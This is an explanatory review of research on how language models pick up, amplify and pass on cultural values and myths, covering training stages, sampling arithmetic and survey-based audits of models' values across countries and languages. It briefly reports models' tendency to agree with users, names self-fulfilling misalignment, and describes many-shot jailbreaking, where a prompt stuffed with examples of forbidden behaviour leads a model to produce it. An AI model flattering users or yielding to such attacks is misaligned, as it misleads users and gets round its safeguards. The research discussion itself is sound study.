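# How Language Models Reproduce and Pass On Cultural Values and Myths, Including Myths About AI

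## How a chatbot could pass on values and stories

A large language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large amount of text, to predict how a piece of writing continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that their developers have trained further to hold conversations. People wrote most of the text these models learned from, which includes novels, news, encyclopaedia articles, sermons, advertising and decades of arguments on internet forums. Besides facts and grammar, this text contains judgements about how to live, plots that authors use over and over, and popular false beliefs. A chatbot may repeat some of this to its users. Because people in very different countries use the same few models, the repetition might change what they write or think.

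That suspicion is hard to test because internet text is only one of several causes of a chatbot's answer.

### How developers make a chatbot

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of one) that might come next. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) describes what the model has learned after trillions of tokens as an estimate of the probabilities of long word sequences.

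Values enter at this stage through the choice of texts. The philosopher Shannon Vallor told Gordon (2024), in *The AI Mirror*, that the data heavily overrepresent men, English speakers, the wealthy and the cultural products of the Global North. A pretrained model has no single opinion, though. It has learned how often different patterns occur in its training texts, and the prompt determines which of those patterns shape its output. The same model will continue a sermon or an atheist pamphlet, depending on which opening it is given.

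Post-training turns this text predictor into a chatbot. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model keeps learning to predict text, now from instructions paired with good answers. In the preference training that follows, raters (people or other models) choose between two answers to the same question, and the training makes answers like the chosen ones more likely. In one common method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), developers first build a separate reward model that predicts the raters' choices as a numerical score, then train the chatbot to score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the chatbot directly on the pairs, without a reward model. With either method, the writers of the example answers, the raters and the people who instruct the raters all influence the chatbot's values.

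The finished model still produces only probabilities. A procedure called sampling draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats this until the answer is complete. A setting called *temperature* controls how strongly the draw favours the more probable tokens. The user's own words also affect the answer. Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues note in *Machine Culture* (2023) that models have picked up a tendency to repeat the views that users state.

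In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) studied how much each stage of post-training contributes by asking models 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion at intervals during the process. A second model classified the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed. Fine-tuning caused most of the change in the models' stances, and it did so quickly. When a small Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, its average probability of taking a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38, and it reached its new position within the first tenth of the training. The same model trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, hardly became more neutral, but its support for immigration rose by 0.15. Both results matched the training data, since about 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral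 and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive.

Nobody assembled either collection to teach values. WildChat's neutral tone probably comes from GPT-3.5, the chatbot whose replies it records, so in this case one model learned its way of handling controversy from another.

Preference training on two popular datasets then changed little, because the preferred and rejected answers differed in style but hardly in stance. Bhatia and colleagues then wrote pairs of answers that took opposite sides. Training on these pairs with DPO strengthened a stance that fine-tuning had already favoured, but moved the model only partway towards a stance that fine-tuning had not favoured. PPO barely moved the model. The models were small (up to 8 billion parameters) and the data was public, so commercial chatbots, whose makers may choose preference data with values in mind, could turn out differently.

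Models can also pick up stories late in training. They repeatedly write fiction with a lighthouse and a character named Elias. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Hamilton and Mimno traced that pattern to 3,053 stories in the post-training data of one open model. A reader who saw the lighthouse often enough might reasonably have mistaken it for a deep-rooted theme in Western literature.

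### Values, frames and two kinds of myth

A *cultural value* is a shared judgement about what matters or how to live, such as how much personal choice matters relative to family duty. A *narrative frame* is a recurring way of describing events that sets who acts, who is to blame and how things end. For example, a newspaper can describe a factory closure as a story of greedy owners or of unfair foreign competition and get every fact right in both versions.

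People writing about AI shift between two senses of *myth*. It can mean a traditional or stock story, like Prometheus's theft of fire, and pointing out that such a story never happened doesn't refute it. It can also mean a widely held false belief, like the belief that people use only a tenth of their brains. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi trace current debate back to the science fiction of the 1990s and its "Singularity", a moment when machines rapidly surpass human intelligence and transform the world. They call this a myth in both senses, as a stock story and as one that misleads people about the technology. A reader could accept their account of where the story came from and still think the prediction is sound.

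A text or a model's output has a *slant* when it consistently favors one side of a question, whether or not anyone intended it to.

### The chain of claims

The worry that chatbots pass on values and myths involves a series of claims, and each could be true even if the ones before and after it are false.

| Claim | What researchers must compare | Studies that can do it |
|---|---|---|
| A source text carries a slant | One body of text with another, or with the known facts | Content analysis of books, news and training data |
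| *Reproduction*: a model's output shows the same values or stories as that source | The output with the source | Questionnaires and analyses of model writing can show a likeness; training experiments and searches of training data can show a cause |
| *Amplification*: the output is more one-sided or more uniform than the source | The output with the measured proportions in the source | Training on text of known composition |
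| *Transmission*: people's own views or writing move towards the model's slant | People who used the model with similar people who did not | Randomised experiments on users |
| The result returns to public culture and to the training data of later models | Public writing, and successive models, over time | Retelling chains, observation of chatbots in use, training on model output |

A slant that a model repeats has little effect on public opinion if users ignore it. A model can also persuade people of something that no source text contained. A model that learned from stories about badly behaved machines might behave badly as a result, which is called self-fulfilling misalignment.

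Amplification is the claim that people make most casually. How closely a chatbot's answers match a survey of the population is not evidence of whether it amplified its training text, because people who write on the internet are not a random sample of adults. Suppose (with invented numbers) that 60% of a country's adults hold view A in a survey, and that a chatbot expresses view A in 80% of its answers. If 85% of the relevant training text expressed view A, the model has toned its source down. Or the text may have been evenly split, and raters who liked view A raised the share to 80%. The survey comparison does show how well the chatbot represents the population, which matters to the people it represents badly.

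*The Storyteller in the Model*, a literature review by Rigby, Saremi and colleagues (2026), runs into the same difficulty. It argues that models inherit the heroes, villains and underdogs of human storytelling, along with its plots of tension and resolution. Part of its evidence is a finding that models play virtuous characters well and do worse the more villainous the character becomes. The researchers who ran that test mainly blamed safety training, but Rigby and colleagues attribute the effect to human text, in which they believe well-meaning characters predominate. The finding fits either explanation, though safety training seems more likely because fiction has plenty of convincing villains. Rigby and colleagues concede that repeated retraining on human judgements makes it hard to trace a habit to the original text.

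Their further claim, that inherited story patterns grow stronger as a conversation lengthens, has weaker support. It relies mostly on *many-shot jailbreaking*, an attack in which the prompt contains so many examples of forbidden behaviour that the model produces it too. This is good evidence that models imitate examples in the prompt, but it has little to do with plots learned in pretraining.

### How a model can exaggerate

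A model can exaggerate a view even if nobody intends it to and none of its sources are extremist. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 60% of the source text on some question takes view A and 40% takes view B, and that a model has learned these proportions exactly. If it answers at temperature 1, it gives view A 60% of the time, which reproduces the split without amplifying it.

Lowering the temperature makes the model give the more likely view more often. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability p to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. At T = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so view A's probability of 0.6 becomes 0.36 and the other view's 0.4 becomes 0.16. After rescaling, view A's share is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or about 69%. As T approaches zero, that share approaches 100%.

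Preference training can have a larger effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the standard result for training against a reward model, in which the new probability of an answer is its old probability times exp(reward/β), again rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes moving away from the starting model, so a large β keeps the chatbot close to where it began and a small one lets the raters' preferences change it more. If exp(reward/β) is three times larger for view A than for view B, their starting shares of 0.6 and 0.4 become 1.8 and 0.4 before rescaling, and A ends up with 1.8/2.2, or about 82%.

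Odds make the pattern plainer. Preference training multiplies the odds of A against B, and a lower temperature raises them to a power:

| Invented example | Odds of A against B | Share of answers with view A |
|---|---|---|
| Source text | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| Sampling at temperature 0.7 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| Sampling at temperature 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| Preference training with a factor of 3 for A | 4.5 to 1 | 82% |
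| The same with β halved | 13.5 to 1 | 93% |
| Factor of 3, then sampling at temperature 0.5 | about 20 to 1 | 95% |

Training can amplify a majority view even when the raters are no more one-sided than the source text. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) gives a formula for a choice between two answers, in which each answer's old probability is multiplied by the share of raters who prefer it, and the results are rescaled to add up to 100%. If the text and the raters both favour view A by 60 to 40, its probability rises to 69%, because the majority's preference is in effect counted twice. The paper calls the extreme case, in which the minority answer disappears, preference collapse. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reaches the same result for training with no pull towards the starting model, where all the probability goes to the top-rated answer.

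Raters' preferences could shift the output toward either view. If raters favoured B by a factor of three, view A would fall from 60% to 33%, making B the more common view in the output, unlike in the source. However, there is some reason to expect raters to favour what is already common. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that raters tend to prefer answers to which the untuned model already assigns a high probability, even when the answers are equally correct.

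The arithmetic is also a simplification, because temperature acts on single tokens rather than whole opinions, and practical training only approximates the formula. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of the mixture directly by controlling it. The researchers took American survey questions on which two groups give different majority answers, such as Democrats and Republicans or people with more and less education. They wrote 25 variants of each question and built training sets in which one group's answer made up anywhere from 0% to 100% of the examples. Their amplification score measures how far the model's rate of siding with a group exceeds that group's share of the training examples. A model trained on 70% Democratic answers that then sided with Democrats over Republicans 82% of the time would score +12 points.

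On questions covered in training, the average scores for three models and three pairs of groups ranged from +5.5 to +14.2 points. Liu and colleagues counted only each model's most probable answer, which amounts to sampling at temperature zero, but the amplification persisted when they used the full probabilities. It was weakest when training ended with GRPO, a reinforcement method that scores several sampled answers against one another. It also shrank when the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, and agreement was then almost proportional to the mixture.

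On questions left out of the training, however, the models still moved towards the group with more examples, but by less than the mixture would warrant, with scores from −17.7 to +0.8. The same training thus exaggerated a slant on familiar questions and weakened it on new ones. A claim of amplification requires this kind of comparison, but this one covers only models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and training sets made of survey answers. Nobody has made the same comparison for a commercial chatbot and all of its training text.

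Fine-tuning does not always narrow a model's output either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that supervised fine-tuning does not inherently increase or reduce variety, and that some models become more varied than the text they should imitate. This is hard to reconcile with the strong amplification in Liu and colleagues' fine-tuned models. Perhaps training on short, repeated survey answers affects a model differently from training on ordinary prose. The evidence points more clearly to a loss of variety, or *homogenisation*, after preference training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites tests with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. After preference training, repeated sampling produced only answers with the same meaning for between 40% and 79% of the questions.

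*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that a post-trained model can describe a spread of opinion fairly well yet fail to reproduce it when researchers ask for one answer at a time. A model might correctly describe a 60–40 split and still give the majority's answer in nearly every conversation. Researchers who only ask a model how opinions are distributed can therefore misjudge which opinions users see.

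### Three accounts of what a model does to culture

Vallor, who teaches at the University of Edinburgh, thinks of these systems as mirrors. In New Humanist (2024), she compares training data to light and the learning algorithm to the surface of the glass. Just as a mirror cannot reflect light that misses it, a model cannot reflect people whose books and talk nobody digitised. No mirror is neutral either, since its coating can magnify some things and shrink others. On her account, the image always shows the past. A passage from her book, quoted in Technology and Society's *Book Review*, describes AI tools as "narrowly reflecting only the dominant statistical patterns in our data history".

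The mirror account predicts that chatbots will reproduce whatever dominated the digitised record, with marginal groups faint or missing. Vallor also expects amplification. She told Gordon about an Amazon recruitment tool that marked down applications containing the word "women's", and about an American hospital algorithm that ranked white patients above sicker Black ones. Both cases are warnings, but neither system was a chatbot. The hospital algorithm erred because it used past spending as a stand-in for medical need, and the problem grew worse because many hospitals installed the same program. That is amplification through wide use, which is different from output that exaggerates its source.

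The mirror metaphor is weak as a theory because almost any result fits it. Output that matches a model's source counts as reflection, and output that doesn't match counts as distortion by the mirror's coating. The metaphor's more substantive claim, that such a system can show only the past, is too strong for systems that learn from reward. Brinkmann and colleagues point to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without any human games, and found better strategies than its makers had. Vallor restricts the metaphor to models of human speech, thought and action, which excludes AlphaGo Zero. But developers now train language models by reward as well, so the boundary she relies on has become hard to draw.

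Farrell and colleagues compare large models with markets, bureaucracies and print. A price condenses many facts about supply and demand into a number that a buyer can use without knowing those facts, and a government statistic similarly condenses facts about a population. Such summaries are useful, but the detail they discard can't be recovered. They see a language model as a summary of human writing that people can also rearrange and put to new uses. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers.

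Farrell and Shalizi explain in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that training for good average performance makes models more accurate in common situations but less accurate in rare ones. Errors should therefore be most common when the topic is a small group, a thinly documented place or anything new, often with no sign to the user that the answer is less reliable. That suggests models will make culture more uniform, but Farrell and colleagues leave open whether they will homogenise or fragment it, because developers could also build systems in which models with different perspectives argue with each other. They are much more certain that large models are not intelligent agents. This is the most contestable part of their account, but how models pass on values and stories depends little on it, because things that aren't agents, such as prices, can also change what people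 do.

Brinkmann and colleagues start from the theory of cultural evolution, which treats culture as information that people acquire from one another. Like living things, culture changes through variation (new traits appear), transmission (people learn them) and selection (some spread and others disappear). They argue that machines now take part in all three. In this framework, people learn from a chatbot, and its raters and users decide which of its behaviors persist.

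The machine-culture account's most distinctive prediction about myths concerns selection. Brinkmann and colleagues conjecture that training on human feedback could spread "highly believable myths", meaning false beliefs, because raters may reward stories that suit human intuition over ones that are true. This could happen even if the source text did not favour the myth. A researcher who found such a myth would look for its origin in the source text under the mirror account, but in the raters' choices under the machine-culture account. Brinkmann and colleagues present these conjectures as tentative, and Bhatia and colleagues give some reason for caution, since in their tests ordinary preference data did little to change what models had learned from fine-tuning.

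Brinkmann and colleagues also consider what happens when machine-written text is used to train later models. They suggest that models might lose variety by learning from each other's text, or that each person's chatbot might agree with that person so consistently that people lose a shared picture of the world. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) reviews proofs that the variety of a model's output shrinks towards zero if each generation trains only on the output of the one before. It also cites an argument that languages with little text would suffer first. Real training sets mix human and machine text, so the proofs describe an extreme case.

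Values can also pass between models in less obvious ways. Liu and colleagues took models with a known political, educational or religious leaning, had them answer general-knowledge, language and arithmetic questions, and trained smaller models on those answers alone. The smaller models picked up the leaning, although no question in the training text explicitly asked for an opinion.

Experimental evidence supports part of the machine-culture account. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025), again with Brinkmann as first author, describes an experiment with 30 populations, each made up of five generations of eight members. Each generation after the first learned from the one before. In 15 of the populations, three members of the first generation were machines that had found a strategy people seldom discover by themselves. According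 to the German science news service Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, the best strategy survived across several generations of people in most of the groups that had started with machines. So a trait that originates in a machine can persist in a human group after the machine is gone. The experiment leaves it uncertain whether values would spread in the same way, because people can check the result of a problem-solving strategy, while a view about family duty has no such result to check.

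## Questionnaire studies of the values in models' answers

To find out which values a chatbot expresses, researchers can simply give it a survey that people have already answered. The World Values Survey has asked people about religion, family, politics and trust since 1981. Its most recent wave, from 2017 to 2022, covers more than 60 countries, usually with over 1,000 respondents in each. Researchers ask a model the same questions and look for the country whose answers are closest to the model's. This tests how well the model represents each population, but not whether it amplifies the values in its training text.

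### From ten answers to a point on a map

Much of this work uses a map that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel developed from the survey. Its horizontal axis runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values such as tolerance and personal choice. Its vertical axis runs from traditional values, which emphasize religion and national pride, to secular ones. Researchers group the countries on the map into regions such as Protestant Europe, Latin America and the Confucian countries.

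A country's position depends on ten survey questions. They ask about happiness, trust in other people, authority, signing petitions, religion, national pride, political priorities, the qualities children should learn, and whether certain contested acts are justifiable. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models*, introduced a way to place a language model on the same map. Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026), in *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, describe the procedure in detail:

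1. Put each question to the model in its original wording and tell it to reply with a number only. On the happiness question, 1 means "very happy" and 4 means "not at all happy".
2. Ask again with slightly different openings, such as "average person" or "typical human being", so that the result doesn't hang on one phrase.
3. Convert each answer to a standard score by subtracting the human average for that question and dividing by the human standard deviation. If people average 1.9 on happiness with a standard deviation of 0.7, a model's answer of 2 becomes 0.1/0.7, or about 0.14.
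4. Combine the ten standard scores into two, using weights from the human data. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, chooses the weights so that two numbers capture as much as possible of the differences between people.
5. Fit the two scores to the scale of the map by multiplying the horizontal one by 1.81 and adding 0.38, and multiplying the vertical one by 1.61 and subtracting 0.01. Then average the positions from the different openings.
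6. Measure the straight-line distance from the model to each country or region.

In an example with invented scores, step 4 gives a model 0.9 and 0.5, which step 5 turns into about 2.0 and 0.8. If country P lies at (1.7, 0.4), the model is 0.3 away horizontally and 0.4 vertically, so the distance is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. If country Q lies at (−1.0, −0.7), the distance is √(3.0² + 1.5²) ≈ 3.35. The model's answers look much more like P's than Q's.

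Ten answers become two numbers, so two models could give different answers about trust and petitions and still have the same position. The country's position is also an average over people who disagree with one another.

### What an average leaves out

Suppose 10% of a country's people strongly agree with some statement, 60% agree, 20% disagree and 10% strongly disagree. A model that answers "agree" every time matches the majority but never expresses the views of the other 40%. If the options are numbered from 1 to 4, the model's average of 2.0 is also close to the country's average of 2.3.

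For this reason, many newer studies compare whole distributions of answers, usually with the *Wasserstein distance*. This is the smallest average number of steps that answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. In the example, 10% of answers must move one step to "strongly agree", 20% one step to "disagree" and 10% two steps to "strongly disagree", an average of 0.5 steps. Dividing by 3, the largest possible distance on a four-point scale, gives 0.17, and subtracting that from 1 gives an alignment score of 0.83. That is a high score for a model whose answers don't vary at all, and many published scores lie between 0.8 and 0.9.

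*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) asked models how important God is in life on a scale from 1 to 10. Among American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, 37% had answered 10 and the rest were spread widely. Bielik, a Polish model answering on behalf of such men, chose 5 in 90% of its replies. That answer poorly describes a country where 39% answer 10, even though it is not very far from the American average of 6.7.

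### Which countries the models resemble

Tao and colleagues tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, and found that all five gave answers resembling those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The results are now mainly of historical interest because the models are old.

Newer models show a similar lean, with some complications. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) gave eight models 144 survey questions and asked what percentage of people would choose each option. GPT-5 had the highest average alignment score across countries, 0.86. DeepSeek-R1, from a Chinese company, scored about 0.90 for the United States and 0.89 for Chile, but only 0.79 for Egypt and Myanmar. Its answers were not especially close to Chinese opinion, although it handles the Chinese language well.

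Liu, Kaneko and Chu suspect that the abundance of English and Spanish text online explains much of this, but Slovakia and Mongolia also scored surprisingly high, and neither has a large share of the internet. Part of the answer may be that some countries are easy to match because their opinions are close to the world average. DeepSeek-R1 matched the United States about as well as that average did, but it matched Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia less well than the average. So a high score can mean that a model has learned something about a country, or just that the country's opinions are fairly typical.

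It is unclear whether a model's answers favour the values of the country where its developers work. *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models* (Kan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Western models' answers put values like autonomy first, while Chinese models' answers favour values like harmony. Czolgowski and Iyasele found no home advantage when they compared an American, a Polish and a Chinese model. The Chinese one, Qwen3-4B, did worst on Chinese respondents, with a distance of 0.436 on a scale from 0 to 1. But they used only one question, about God, Qwen was by far the smallest of the three, and they had to use Slovak respondents in place of Polish ones. The two findings are also compatible, since a model could rank harmony above autonomy and still be wrong about how secular China is.

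Eren and colleagues tried to move five open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) around the map by having them answer the ten questions as if they worked in each of 234 occupations. For most occupations, the answers stayed near Protestant Europe. Answers given as auditors, insurers and cybersecurity analysts moved towards the secular side, closer to the Confucian countries, while those given as pastors moved towards Latin America. Hardly any occupation's answers came close to the African-Islamic region. The researchers had no survey of real auditors or pastors to compare with the models' answers, so the shifts may reflect stereotypes or be fairly accurate. A user who mentions a job may change the values in the answer without meaning to.

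The largest study casts some doubt on matching models to countries. For *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) sent 150,000 queries to each of 106 models. They placed the models' answers, and those of about 95,000 survey respondents, in a space with ten dimensions, one for each of ten basic values such as security, tradition and self-direction. Most models were further from their closest country than any two countries were from each other. The answers of 11 out of 21 representative models also varied less than those of the least varied country. Most of the leading models were closest to a type of person who strongly values novelty, power and independence, and only about 10% of respondents are of that type.

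This need not contradict Tao and colleagues, because a model can be closer to Protestant Europe on the map than to anywhere else and still be too far away to answer like any real population. The models also differ considerably from one another. Zhang, Chen and colleagues put the average distance between people at 0.527. Doubao 1.5, a Chinese model, lay 0.536 from the global human average, while Gemini 2.5 Pro lay 1.505 away. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 had at least three times the spread of any GPT model in the comparison.

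### An audit of advice on personal dilemmas

People ask chatbots for advice more often than they ask them to rate their national pride, and a model that gives careful answers to a survey might still favour one set of values when somebody asks whether to get divorced. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested this with ten dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage or leave a degree that one's parents chose. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash advised users from ten countries. The prompts were in English or the local language, with or without a sentence naming the user's country. Two other models rated the 840 answers from 1 (strongly collectivist, putting family and community first) to 5 (strongly individualist).

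Jeripity Venkata used the World Values Survey to score the values of each user's country, and subtracted that score from the rating. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the country score. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85, and was 0.82 for India. Japan was the only country where the advice was more collectivist than the country score, by 0.43. GPT-5.4 and Claude had almost the same average gap, about 0.9, and Gemini's was half as large. Advice about marriage and women's careers was the most individualist relative to the survey. When an employee wanted to challenge a manager, the models were slightly more deferential than expected from the survey.

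These gaps depend on the country scores, which have serious problems. The paper gives India's score on women's careers as 2.08 in the text and 1.00 in an appendix. Several other countries have scores of exactly 1 or 5, which the paper explains as national averages at the end of the answer scale, but this would require every respondent in the country to have given the same extreme answer. The scores may instead be relative, with 1 and 5 marking the most extreme countries. If so, subtracting them from ratings on a different scale does not give a meaningful number. Some of the survey questions are also loose substitutes, such as using attitudes to divorce to represent attitudes to arranged marriage.

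The ratings themselves don't depend on the country scores, and they are more informative:

| User's country, as stated in an English prompt | Average rating of the advice |
|---|---|
| United States (no country stated) | 4.23 |
| Germany | 4.40 |
| Nigeria | 3.78 |
| China | 3.50 |
| Mexico | 3.50 |
| Japan | 3.50 |
| India | 3.05 |

The models adapted to the user's country, though most of the advice stayed on the individualist side of the midpoint. They treated Japanese users much like Chinese and Mexican ones. Jeripity Venkata attributes the Japanese result to outdated stereotypes of a group-minded Japan, but it seems to come mainly from Japan's high country score of 4.07. Liu, Kaneko and Chu also found that models match recent survey waves better than older ones, which is some evidence that the models' picture of the world isn't outdated.

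The ratings themselves need some caution because the two judges agreed only moderately (their scores had a correlation of 0.575). Their instructions also named the user's country, so they may have rated the same advice differently for an Indian and a German. Another problem is that the dilemmas tend to reveal what the user wants, and chatbots are inclined to agree with their users. For example, the wife whose husband expects her to stop working tells the chatbot that she does not want to give up her career. Agreement with users can't fully explain the results, because the employee who was certain that the manager was wrong still received cautious advice. The audit gives reasonable evidence that three recent models favour individual choice in family matters, but much weaker evidence about how far that advice departs from what people in Lagos or Delhi would want.

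### Does the language of the question matter?

A model's values might change with the language of the prompt if it learned Chinese from Chinese writers and English from English-speaking ones. *Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (Lu, Song and Zhang, 2025) found such a change in GPT and in ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. Both gave more *interdependent* answers in Chinese, which put the group's goals before the individual's, and more *holistic* ones, which explain events by their context, while their English answers were more independent and analytic.

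MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn't culturally neutral, research finds* describes some of the tasks. The models rated statements such as "I respect decisions made by my group", chose between pairs of circles with different amounts of overlap to represent a relationship, and judged whether someone's behaviour came from personality or from the situation. They also recommended an insurance slogan. GPT leaned towards the one about "your family's future" in Chinese and the one about "your future" in English.

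In *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs*, Sun and Wang (2025) objected that the original study's two models and 4 to 12 items per task were too few to support a general conclusion. They tested eight models, four American and four Chinese, with 30 to 60 items in each of their main experiments. Prompt language had almost no overall effect. In the experiment on whether relationships improve, switching languages changed the average answer by 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Nature Human Behaviour*, which had published the original study, declined to publish the criticism.

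This was not a straightforward replication, however. Lu, Song and Zhang had not released their items or prompts, so Sun and Wang wrote new ones from the psychological scales that the original study cited. Several of their choices could have hidden a language effect:

- Their sample prompt told the models not to assume anything about a person's cultural background, and to give a neutral rating if the scenario lacked detail.
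- In the experiment on explaining behaviour, models had to answer as an "average Chinese person" in both languages. This might remove the very difference that the experiment was looking for.
- The experiment that replaced the collectivism scales asked questions such as how likely two people in conflict are to get on better over time. That measures belief in change, which is different from loyalty to a group.
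- Models had to justify every answer, which the original study did not require.

The models were also newer, with GPT-4.1 replacing a 2023 version of GPT-4. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement, but nobody can tell which one does without the original items. The complaint about the small number of unpublished items is still valid, since outsiders cannot check what Lu, Song and Zhang measured.

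Sun and Wang's averages also hide differences between models. When the models explained behaviour, three of the eight answered differently in the two languages. Qwen's ratings were 0.57 points higher in Chinese on a seven-point scale, while those of GPT and ERNIE were about 0.18 lower. These results are poor evidence for a consistent Chinese or English set of values, but they do suggest that language makes some difference.

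Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, found the same kind of inconsistency when they tested an American model, GPT-4o, and a Chinese one, ERNIE 4.5, in both English and Chinese. They ran each of eight tasks 100 times per combination of model and language. When the models explained why a worker kept arriving late, they emphasized collective causes slightly more in Chinese than in English (3.05 against 2.93 on a seven-point scale), as people would. When describing a picture, East Asians usually mention more background detail than Americans, but the models listed more objects in English than in Chinese (10.9 against 10.1). This may be because the English answers were wordier.

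In a word-grouping task, GPT-4o and ERNIE shifted in opposite directions between Chinese and English, so averaging their scores hid the effect of language. When asked which two of *seagull*, *sky* and *dog* belong together, East Asians more often pair the seagull with the sky (a relationship) and Americans more often pair it with the dog (a category). Higher scores mean more relational answers. GPT-4o scored 8.90 in Chinese and 7.30 in English, in line with the human pattern, while ERNIE scored 5.30 in Chinese and 6.78 in English. The two models' averages were almost equal, at 7.10 in Chinese and 7.04 in English.

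| | Lu and colleagues | Sun and Wang | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5 | Eight, including GPT-4.1 and ERNIE 4.5 | GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5, plus two image generators |
| Test material | 4–12 items per task, unpublished | 30–60 new items per main experiment, published | Eight tasks, 100 runs for each model and language |
| Sampling temperature | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Effect of Chinese prompts | Both models shift as people would | Little overall, with scattered shifts in both directions | Depends on the task and the model, with some reversals |

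Other studies find different effects of language. Liu, Kaneko and Chu found that, in over 82% of 240 comparisons, a model came closer to a country's survey answers when it read the questions in that country's language. For China, the average closeness score rose from 0.812 to 0.837. They used the survey's own translations and measured closeness to real opinion, so a model could score higher in Chinese without giving more collectivist answers.

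In the advice audit, Jeripity Venkata compared local-language prompts with English prompts that named the same country. The local language made Claude's advice 0.14 points more collectivist and Gemini's 0.14 points more individualist, but did not reliably change GPT-5.4's. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* reports that models judged a friend's depression to be more severe, and were more likely to recommend a therapist, when the same description was in English instead of Chinese, a difference that could matter more to a user.

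Asking a question in another language can change a model's answer, but it doesn't reliably switch the model from one culture's values to another's. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) point out in *Multilingual != Multicultural* that fluency in a language doesn't guarantee familiarity with its speakers' values. Political answers can also differ by language, partly because the training data includes state media.

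### Unstable answers

All these results assume that a model's answers reflect something that stays stable when the prompt's wording changes. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan and colleagues, 2025) questions this assumption. Hu and colleagues cite it as evidence that changes in prompt format can affect models' answers more than culture affects people's. If so, rearranging the answer options could move a model from Sweden to Brazil on the map, and its position there would be weak evidence of its values.

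Such effects can be large. Sun and Wang gave each scenario in two versions, one of which added a reminder that people often grow and change. The reminder raised the models' estimates of improvement by 0.165 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 30 times as much as switching languages did. Some of that shift may be reasonable, since the reminder is relevant to the question and would probably influence people as well. Still, its size means that a careless translation could easily produce a larger difference than the cultural one under study.

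Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 gave inconsistent answers to more than half of the questions in a subjective task (choosing a suitable emoji), even at a low temperature. Over many value questions, though, each model's answers fluctuated around a stable centre. This is evidence that the answers are not purely random, and it supports studies that average over many prompts more than those that rely on a single run. The centre still depends partly on the situations the prompts describe. Social pressure in a scenario easily changed how much weight models gave to power, pleasure and novelty, but it had little effect on their concern for other people.

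An answer that never varies can also be uninformative. Hu and colleagues asked how often the models would ideally like to feel various emotions. When prompted in English, ERNIE gave calm, positive feelings the highest possible rating in all 100 runs. They attribute this to preference training, which they think produced a relentlessly positive "service persona". That is plausible, but they did not test a version of the model without this training.

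### Prompting and fine-tuning as remedies

The easiest remedy is *cultural prompting*, telling a model to answer as a person from a named country or group would. Tao and colleagues found that this brought the answers of GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o closer to the survey results for 71–81% of countries and territories.

A cultural prompt can also bring a model's answers closer to a country's while still leaving them far away. In the invented example above, the model started 3.35 away from country Q. Suppose that a cultural prompt moves it to (0.2, −0.1). The distance falls to √(1.2² + 0.6²), or about 1.34, which counts as an improvement. But the model is still more than twice as far from Q as it was from P without a cultural prompt.

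Liu, Kaneko and Chu obtained larger gains by combining methods. These are the average scores for China across their eight models:

| Prompt | In English | In Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| No country named | 0.812 | 0.837 |
| Model told to answer as a Chinese person | 0.836 | 0.859 |
| The same, with five examples of real Chinese opinion | 0.860 | 0.877 |

Naming the country in English worked about as well as translating the questions. The examples helped further, but they require survey data, which a developer might have but an ordinary user won't. Some values are also hard to change by prompting. Zhang, Chen and colleagues judged that prompts were enough to adjust six of ten values in a small Llama model and seven in a small Qwen model, but that changing the importance of power required further training in both.

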